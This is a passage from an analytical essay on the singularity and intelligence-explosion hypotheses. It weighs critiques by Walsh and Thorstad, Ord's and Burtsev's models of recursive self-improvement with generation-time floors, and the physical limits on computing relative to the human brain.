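Physics limits what any machine can do, but those limits matter here only if they are close to human level. Walsh thinks that intelligence may also have limits that come from its own complexity. He compares them to Dunbar's number, a limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger social groups, and this pattern suggests a limit of about 100 to 250 relationships for humans. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near a similar limit, or that the limit must be far above us.

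A limit just above human level would make superintelligence impossible, no matter how fast or slowly AI improved. Dunbar's number, the number of stable relationships a person can maintain, is poor evidence for such a limit, because group size rises with brain size and engineers can build computers much bigger than a skull. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also evidence that people had not reached the limit in mathematics. Some individual tasks do have a ceiling, such as Yampolskiy's example of checkers, which researchers solved in 2007, so no greater intelligence could play it better. That tells us little about general ability, which covers many tasks that nobody has solved.

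Walsh's last argument comes from the theory of computation. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponentially faster computers hardly help. If a problem with n items takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items in the same time, and a machine a billion times as fast only thirty more. Other problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case. An example is determining whether any given program will ever stop.

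Yampolskiy correctly replies that a superintelligence does not have to solve undecidable problems, since plenty of problems at every level of difficulty are solvable. People face the same barriers, so the barriers do not stop a machine from being far better than people. Walsh himself notes that much of AI relies on shortcuts that work well in practice, although these shortcuts also have limits. Computational complexity would prevent an intelligence explosion only if improving AI were one of the very hard problems, which is close to what Felten suspects.

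### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad's target is a finite one, so his critics cannot answer him by saying that nobody believes in infinity. The hypothesis he attacks has three parts:

- AI systems improve their own general intelligence.
- This intelligence grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period.
- The growth continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future.

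One version of the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad cites requires AI to reach at least 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI can come close to the human level, and disputes only the growth claimed beyond that. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20. Defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore usually assume faster-than-exponential growth.

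His general complaint is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He then gives four more specific reasons for doubt.

Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, which leaves the cleverest fish and those that swim deepest. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

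A bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of a procedure can be made as fast as anyone likes and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole procedure becomes at most ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations are obvious candidates for the slow tenth. One reader of the Global Priorities Institute summary objected that the inputs to AI can substitute for one another. If data runs short, for instance, developers can look for algorithms that need less of it or use more computing to generate it. Such substitution helps, but it is never perfect. Even with a bottleneck, a large speed-up may still be possible. AI research that went ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year, which might well be enough for an explosion that later stops.

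Money and physics limit how much hardware can improve. Thorstad cites forecasts that Moore's law will end this decade if it has not ended already. He defines the law by transistor counts, but computing can keep getting cheaper in other ways. In their 2026 estimates, Genewein and colleagues still assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year.

Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it, though this depends heavily on how one measures intelligence. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure that showed consistent exponential gains. In 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a candidate based on how long a person would need to do the tasks that an AI can complete. This measure has grown exponentially, but a task that takes twice as long does not obviously require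 twice as much intelligence.

### Did Chalmers and Bostrom answer these doubts?

Thorstad argues that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person does not support the proportionality thesis. He objects that the example comes only from the early days of computing and that it treats intelligence as if it were design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have done what he did. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone does not help, since it is unclear that Turing's machines could design anything. This is a fair criticism of Chalmers's evidence, but it leaves open whether the thesis is true.

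Bostrom offered several reasons to expect that AI will be easy to improve. Thorstad accepts that engineers could speed up a brain emulation, give an AI more to read or buy it more hardware, but he sees no reason to expect these gains to last long. He thinks the suggestion that one missing insight might produce superintelligence does little more than restate the hope for it.

Thorstad also accuses Bostrom of misreading history. In his example of hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that a roughly constant research effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, which would mean that each unit of capacity has been getting easier to add. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of adding capacity, has been rising, and that Bostrom's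 equation would not even give exponential growth.

Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion does not follow for hardware. With a doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the last but added twice as much capacity. The effort per unit of capacity, which is what Bostrom means by recalcitrance, therefore fell by more than 40 per cent with every doubling.

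The same figure barely changes Yudkowsky's series, in which every doubling of computing power makes the researchers think twice as fast. Each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the last instead of 50 per cent, and the whole series would last 4.7 years instead of 4. Diminishing returns of this size would do much less than slow factories to stop a speed explosion. Thorstad's conclusion therefore has to rest on his other claim, that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware.

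Sevilla made a more general version of this point in the discussion, arguing that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most kinds of work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Matthew Barnett did not see the distinction, since economists generally think technological innovation drives long-term growth. But Riley Harris, who wrote the summary, pointed out that an AI able to do most people's jobs might still not be able to overpower everyone.

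In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson accept part of the criticism. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The speaker's abstract for *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a short burst of self-improvement credible. Thorstad's arguments are much weaker against these modest versions. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

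Thorstad also became a little more cautious, calling the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) but "undersupported" in the published abstract. The later claim is easier to defend, but new evidence about AI research could also overturn it more easily.

### Which conclusions the arguments threaten

Any argument that rules out an intelligence explosion also rules out a literal singularity in intelligence. The table shows what else each argument would imply if it were correct.

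| Argument | Would it rule out an intelligence explosion? | Would it rule out superintelligence? | Supporting claim about AI that is now out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory predicts infinite growth (Felten) | No | No | None |
| AI improves at a rate set by the logarithm of its intelligence (Felten) | Yes | No, but self-improvement would take centuries | None |
| Human level is not a tipping point (Walsh) | No, but its start would be hard to date | No | None |
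| Being good at a task is not being good at learning (Walsh) | Only if AI's help with research stays small | No | Deep learning has not helped to improve itself |
| Each gain is half the last (Walsh) | Yes | Yes, unless people or more computers raise the ceiling | None |
| The complexity brake (Allen and Greaves) | No, but it would come later | No, but it would come later | AI must wait for a detailed understanding of the brain |
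| Intelligence has limits (Walsh) | Only if they are near human level | Only if they are near human level | None |
| Some problems are too hard for any computer (Walsh) | Only if improving AI is one of them | No | None |
| Sustained acceleration lacks good evidence (Thorstad) | No, but it would be unwise to count on one | No, though very high levels might take much longer | No plausible measure shows exponential gains |

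## What growth to infinity would require

Yudkowsky's series of doublings, Solomonoff's research community and most of Moravec's equations reach infinity by a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative examines what self-improvement would require to do this, and concludes that reaching infinity this way is harder than the usual equations suggest. The obstacle is the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to produce its improved successor. For a literal singularity, this time would have to shrink towards zero.

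### When the curve becomes vertical

Many models of recursive self-improvement start from one equation:

rate of improvement = k × Aᵖ

Here A is the AI's capability, k sets the overall pace and p is the growth exponent. Each doubling of A has to add twice as much capability as the one before, but A grows 2ᵖ times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
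|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | Never |
| 1/2 | 1.41 times as long | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2 years |

Whenever p is above 1, the doublings get shorter by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

But nothing guarantees that AI progress follows a power of A. Ord therefore gives a test that works for any formula. Let f(A) be the rate of improvement at level A. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

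t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, there is a literal singularity at t*. The rate f(A) must also stay above zero as A increases, or growth will stall. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) had already applied the same test to AI in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*.

If f(A) is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential passes the test, but Ord's counterexample, f(A) = A log A, fails it. A eventually overtakes every exponential because its percentage growth rate keeps rising. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises without limit, so A would take for ever to reach infinity. If k is 1, time is in years and A starts at 10, then A squares itself about every eight months. It passes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after ten years it is still finite, with about 22,000 digits.

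Moravec and Kurzweil had both found growth of this kind. Ord thinks it could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others' ideas spread. He admits that such cases are rare among equations of this type. Squaring the logarithm, which gives A(log A)², is enough to bring the singularity back, and slightly stronger diminishing returns would make growth slower than exponential. He would have treated A log A as little more than a footnote if he had not also considered how long each improvement takes.

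### Improvement comes in steps

The equations above assume that any gain in capability speeds up research immediately, but real feedback takes time. Ord compares it to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are so short that a smooth curve describes them well enough. In AI development, a step can last months or years, because someone has to design, train and test the new system before it can help with the next one.

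Steps change the mathematics completely. Take p = 2 with k = 1, a starting capability of 1 and time in years. The smooth equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that each system instead takes a year to produce its successor, and that the successor's capability is A + A². The levels at the end of each year are

2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 …

The sixth is over 10 trillion. This growth is far faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of steps has taken place by any date and each has added a finite amount. Bigger gains per step don't change this, and neither do shorter steps, as long as no step is shorter than some fixed minimum, such as one second.

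The average doubling time is misleading here because it shrinks towards zero even though there is no singularity. The sixth year contains more than 21 doublings, or one every 17 days, and the average roughly halves each year after that. Ord therefore recommends tracking the generation time separately, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion with a model in which capability grows smoothly rather than in steps, but an improvement helps with research only after a fixed delay for deployment. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. In their example, p = 1.39 and the initial growth rate is equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, capability reaches infinity in 16.65 months. With a delay of three months, the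 number of digits in A eventually doubles about every six months. The proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so it would not cover a system that also had some instantaneous feedback. It is hard to think of a realistic example of such feedback.

A literal singularity is still possible on paper if the generation time keeps falling. Ord's theorem states exactly when it happens:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total.
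- The gains must add up to infinity.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy the condition on time, since they add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. The gains can be small. Adding 1 in every cycle is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. Both conditions must be met, however far either one is exceeded.

Ord shows this with two extreme processes, called here the leaping process and the creeping process. In the leaping process, the nth cycle takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. In the creeping process, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is very slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. Both start with A = 1. After about two months, each has completed four cycles, and A has 620 digits in the leaping process but is only about 3 in the creeping process. Yet only the creeping process has a singularity,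 which comes more than eight years after the start. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how fast it is at any date people care about.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, points out that larger gains in one generation of AI need not make the next arrive sooner, and that checking new systems may require more resources. A better AI could even take longer to replace if its successor needs a longer training run and harder tests.

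### Doubling with a one-month floor

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. If each cycle doubled capability and took half as long as the last, starting at 24 months, capability would become infinite after 48 months, as in Yudkowsky's series. A minimum cycle length of one month would prevent this.

| Cycle | Length with the floor | Time since the start | Capability (start = 1) | Time since the start without the floor |
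|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 2 | 24 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 36 months | 4 | 36 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 42 months | 8 | 42 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 45 months | 16 | 45 months |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 32 | 46.5 months |
| 6 | 1 month | 47.5 months | 64 | 47.25 months |
| 10 | 1 month | 51.5 months | 1,024 | 47.95 months |
| 17 | 1 month | 58.5 months | 131,072 | 16 minutes short of 48 months |

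The first five doublings take 46.5 months. After that, capability doubles every month, and a year later it is about 131,000 times its starting level. The floor on doubling time prevents a singularity at 48 months or any other time, but it delays the 131,000-fold gain by less than eleven months.

A longer floor matters much more:

| Shortest possible cycle | Time to a 1,024-fold gain | Time to a 131,072-fold gain | Literal singularity |
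|---|---|---|---|
| None | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years | After 4 years |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 4.9 years | Never |
| 6 months | 7 years | 10.5 years | Never |
| 12 months | 11 years | 18 years | Never |
| 24 months (no speed-up) | 20 years | 34 years | Never |

Every floor in the table rules out growth to infinity, so the practical question is how long the shortest cycle is. Ord notes that different parts of AI development have very different cycles. Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while improving the main training process takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. But if the model inside the scaffold never changes, these gains will probably soon run out, so the shortest cycle is unlikely to set the pace for long.

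Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases if the generation time has a floor. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

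In the worked example, faster-than-exponential growth lasts 46.5 months, and the fast exponential follows. The example has no ceiling, so the last phase never comes. It also assumes that each cycle doubles capability. If each cycle only added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once cycle length reached its floor.

The ceiling could be far below the best possible intelligence. Ord mentions that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might each impose a lower ceiling. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

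### What infinity would require of hardware

A literal singularity requires infinitely many improvements before a fixed date. Hardware that improves forever is not enough, since steady doubling never reaches infinity.

Nor could a literal singularity happen on fixed hardware. Every cycle of improvement involves at least one operation by a computer, and each cycle has to wait for the one before. A computer with a fixed speed performs only finitely many operations in a year, so it can complete only finitely many cycles. Adding more computers of the same speed doesn't help, because the cycles have to happen in sequence. The speed of hardware would have to rise without limit, and fast enough for all the cycles to fit into a finite time. (The exception is a measure that a single improvement can push to infinity, such as the average time between errors when a system stops making any.)

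This also applies to models in which only software improves. Their equations can have p above 1 and reach infinity with a fixed stock of chips. Taken literally, that would mean getting unlimited work out of a finite number of operations. The infinity appears only because the equations treat progress as smooth and feedback as instantaneous.

The objection that hardware cannot improve endlessly does rule out a literal singularity, but an opponent only needs to show that each cycle takes some minimum time, whether a month or a second. Neither argument counts against the 131,000-fold gain in the worked example.

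### Why modellers use equations that reach infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will become infinite. Researchers use hyperbolic equations because they may describe part of an intelligence explosion better than equally simple alternatives. Similarly, biologists use exponential growth to model a population even though it will eventually run out of food.

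The example with a one-month floor shows that a model can be useful even if it wrongly predicts infinite growth. Ignoring the floor gives exact dates for the first five doublings and puts the tenth about three and a half months too early, while assuming that every doubling takes 24 months puts the tenth more than 15 years too late. The hyperbola fits for only a short time, but capability rises enormously in that time. Like Solomonoff, Ord treats the date of the singularity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then.

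The 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite is a useful warning. Li and colleagues recall that the forecast put the singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

The same caution applies to a recent economic simulation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) report that a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other research sectors "generates a singularity within six years". If improvements take time to feed back into research, a singularity cannot literally occur by that date, but a period of very rapid growth before then still might.

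GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) avoids the problem by defining an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress in months or less. According to Li and colleagues, its supplementary material also uses an equation that reaches infinity, but treats that as the point where the model breaks down. Even a constant speed-up, such as Ord's tenfold example, could meet GovAI's definition.

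### Why short-run data cannot confirm a singularity

In the worked example, growth looks the same for the first 46.5 months with or without a floor. An observer at that point could not tell from the data whether growth would reach infinity in six weeks, as it does without a floor, or never.

Ord argues that the condition for a singularity concerns every level of capability up to infinity, while measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a singularity. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, even though the first few months might suggest hyperbolic growth. Poor returns today don't rule out a singularity either, because later growth could make up for them.

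Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic, and propose estimating p from records of performance and resources by measuring how fast the rate of improvement rises as capability rises. A value above 1 would be some evidence of runaway growth, as Ord agrees. But their proof of a singularity requires p to stay above 1 at every higher level of capability, which past records cannot establish. Their approach is better at ruling out a singularity, because they can prove that capability will not reach infinity in a finite time if limits on power or memory cap the rate of improvement.

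Even detecting acceleration can take a long time. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every new idea arrive and must decide whether the rate is constant or increasing. The observer knows the initial rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas to keep the chance of error to 5 per cent. In their illustration this takes 17.3 months on average, and capability in the model becomes infinite about seven weeks later. If each idea adds only 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 ideas but can decide after about 6.6 months, ten months before capability becomes infinite. Real observers have much less information, because they see new models and published papers but do not know which ideas mattered.

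Small errors in p also matter a great deal when p is close to 1. Li and colleagues used a range of estimates on both sides of 1, with a 74 per cent chance that p was above it. In those cases, the median time to infinity was 17 months, but there was a 7 per cent chance that it would take more than ten years. The average time in those cases was infinite, because values of p barely above 1 give enormously long waits. Li and colleagues present these figures as an illustration of the model, not as a forecast.

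### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, looks for a threshold that researchers could measure. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects:

R = recursive gain ÷ increase in difficulty

Recursive gain is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, after any losses in testing and deployment. The increase in difficulty is how much harder that improvement makes the next one. The effects of an improvement grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

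If the gain and the increase in difficulty are constant and there is no delay, Burtsev's model reduces to the power equation with p = 1 + gain − increase in difficulty, so R is above his threshold of 1 exactly when p is above 1. Burtsev avoids infinity by adding delays and a ceiling, and he agrees with Ord on both. However much effort goes into research, the delay limits how fast improvements can build on one another. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small improvement can double at most every six months. If R is 1.1 with the same delay, doubling takes more than three and a half years.

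Progress gets harder as AI approaches the ceiling, so R eventually falls below 1 again. Burtsev ran scenarios with a six-month delay, and placed human-level AI halfway from today's capability to the ceiling and superintelligence four-fifths of the way.

| Strength of feedback | Highest value of R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
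| None | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, and no data yet support one over another. The results still show that an intelligence explosion can occur with both a fixed delay and a ceiling. With very strong feedback, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less than six months and then levels off. Weak feedback never raises R above 1, but it still makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier.

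Improvements can amplify across the whole field even when R is below 1 inside every laboratory, if laboratories learn enough from each other's advances.

Burtsev differs from Ord mainly in what he thinks is worth measuring. Ord warns that local measurements cannot settle whether growth will reach infinity. Burtsev wants to know whether improvements are amplifying one another now, which local measurements could in principle establish. These views are compatible, but Burtsev's question is more useful for an intelligence explosion, which can stop at any time after reaching superintelligence. It will be hard to answer early, though. Burtsev finds that a system that has only just passed R = 1 looks much like one speeding up for ordinary reasons, such as more money or computers.

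## How much room physics leaves above the human brain

Any physical limit on the speed of computers rules out a literal singularity. Whether it also rules out superintelligence depends on how far the limit lies above the human brain.

### Energy, speed, memory and distance

Erasing information takes energy. Under Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, which isn't always enough to recover the original two.

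The principle does not apply to steps that lose no information. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, credits Charles Bennett with showing in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only such reversible steps. It could in principle draw energy from a battery for each step and then return it. Correcting errors would still dissipate energy, because the computer has to erase the wrong bits.

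Other limits apply even to reversible computers. Bremermann's limit caps processing speed at mc²/h bits per second, where m is the computer's mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. The Bekenstein bound caps memory at 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits for a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, where ħ is h divided by 2π.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of the H100, an AI chip from 2022. A computer as wide as the Earth could run many calculations at once, but a signal would need more than 40 milliseconds to cross it.

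| Limit | Formula | Example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | kT ln 2 joules per erased bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin | Energy efficiency, if the computer erases bits |
| Bremermann's limit | mc²/h bits per second | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram | Processing speed |
| Bekenstein bound | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | 1.6 × 10⁴² for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere | Memory |
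| Speed of light | c | 16 centimetres per cycle at 1.83 gigahertz | Communication between parts |

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Converting the whole kilogram into energy gives about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is four times Bremermann's figure, which Lloyd says critics have faulted as based on a misreading of the uncertainty principle. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each then runs more slowly.

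Nobody knows how to build anything like this. The computer's memory would be a plasma at about 590 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the sun's power output.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, a computer made of them would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) puts the ultimate limit lower than Lloyd did, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. Both limits are still above the figure for ordinary matter.

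A computer could get around a limit per kilogram by adding matter. But nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space the computer can draw on grows at most with the cube of time. Ord makes this point about expansion beyond the solar system. Cubic growth is slower than exponential growth and never reaches infinity, so adding matter does not make a literal singularity possible.

### A brain and a current chip

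Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. One estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Another starts from a part that artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses Landauer's principle to get an upper limit from the brain's energy supply.

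Carlsmith relied most on modelling the brain's mechanisms, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He assumed the right software and enough memory, and neuroscientists have no consensus on these figures.

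Lloyd's limit for one kilogram is more than 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, a gap of 118 doublings. In Yudkowsky's series, where each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, all 118 would take less than four years. The series would reach Lloyd's limit less than a trillionth of a second before the speed became infinite. Other obstacles, such as slow factories, would matter much sooner.

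Today's chips exceed Carlsmith's best guess for the computing power of a brain. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips. When training AI with 8-bit numbers, the site performs up to 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ per chip, or 17 times Carlsmith's figure.

The brain probably still uses energy more efficiently. It runs on about 20 watts, whereas each Rubin chip's share of the site's power is 2,500 watts. By Carlsmith's best guess, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about seven times the Rubin site's 7 × 10¹². His range is so wide that the brain could be anywhere from 700 times as efficient as the site to one-fourteenth as efficient.

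### From the chip to the Landauer limit

Landauer's principle applies to erased bits, so comparing it with a chip requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, assumes ten. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which loses eight bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more.

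With ten erasures per operation, a computer at room temperature could perform at most 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about 5 million times the efficiency of the Rubin site, so a computer at this limit could do on 20 watts what the site does on 100 megawatts. Reaching the limit would take about 22 doublings of efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (2026), AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more efficient each year, which means a doubling about every two years. At that rate, hardware would reach the limit in about 46 years.

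Ten erasures at the minimum energy is a generous assumption. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. They also think storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times the Landauer minimum.

Ho and colleagues estimated a separate limit for silicon chips of the present kind by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. The energy for the wires is hard to reduce because thinner wires have higher resistance, and the charge that each centimetre of wire needs at a given voltage had hardly changed in 15 years. Their estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for precision. They assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of its precision, which gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations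 per joule at 8 bits.

| Assumption | 8-bit operations per joule | Gain over the Rubin site | Doublings | Years at 40 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon chips of the present kind | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 170 times | 7 | 15 |
| Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 50,000 times | 16 | 32 |
| Landauer limit, 100 erasures | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 times | 19 | 39 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 million times | 22 | 46 |

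The silicon estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the number of doublings left could easily be five or ten. It also leaves out reversible chips, optical connections and other designs that might do better. Still, most of the room for improvement below the Landauer limit is beyond what ordinary silicon can reach, and nobody knows whether engineers can keep up the present pace with another technology.

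### Factories, power and price

Efficiency limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became free and nothing else changed, computing would be only eleven times cheaper. If they also achieved the 200-fold gain in efficiency that silicon may have left, computing would be at most about 2,300 times cheaper than in 2023, unless the price of electricity fell. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the whole 2,300-fold gain would take about 19 years.

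Growth in AI hardware has not slowed yet, although Thorstad cited forecasts that Moore's law would end this decade. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. But some of the recent improvement will be hard to repeat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that designers made chips faster by using less precise numbers. They have already gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, so there is little room to go lower.

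Chip supply also depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Three companies make most of the fast memory, which was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Better chip designs do not immediately produce more factories, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

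Electricity could become the main constraint within a decade. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in early 2025 and could perhaps use a hundred times as much. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If AI's total electricity use grew as fast, it would rise a hundredfold in about five and a half years. After that, computing could grow only as fast as people made chips more efficient and built new power stations.

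The energy supply is far from any physical limit. Forethought calculates that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the world economy now uses, and that collecting all the sun's light would provide a billion times more than that. It estimates that better chips and more energy together leave room for hardware to grow about 10¹¹-fold on Earth, or 10²⁰-fold with the whole output of the sun. These are estimates of what physics permits, and they give little indication of what the construction would cost or how long it would take.

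### Experiments that run in real time

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of fundamental limit on a superintelligence, and the physics of computing is only one of them:

- **Physics:** the speed of light and the limits on energy, speed and memory.
- **Real time:** some experiments cannot run faster than the world does.
- **Physical manipulation:** moving and assembling matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
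- **Ignorance:** observations are incomplete and measurements have finite precision.
- **Complexity:** some problems need too much computing, though approximate answers are often good enough.
- **Logic:** no program can settle every mathematical question.

The time that real-world experiments take matters most where a simulation cannot replace them. Weather, living organisms and economies are too complex to simulate precisely for long. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person might design a better study of how a treatment affects people over ten years, but it would still have to wait ten years for the results.

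This could slow AI research too. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI might have to form new concepts from observation and test them against the physical world. Its self-improvement could then go no faster than experimental science. That would be a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion but a much weaker objection to superintelligence, since human scientists also have to wait for their experiments.

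Genewein and colleagues caution that their list does not show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. General limits rule out omniscience and omnipotence, but they rarely settle what a machine could do in a particular case.

### Could the ceiling be close to human level?

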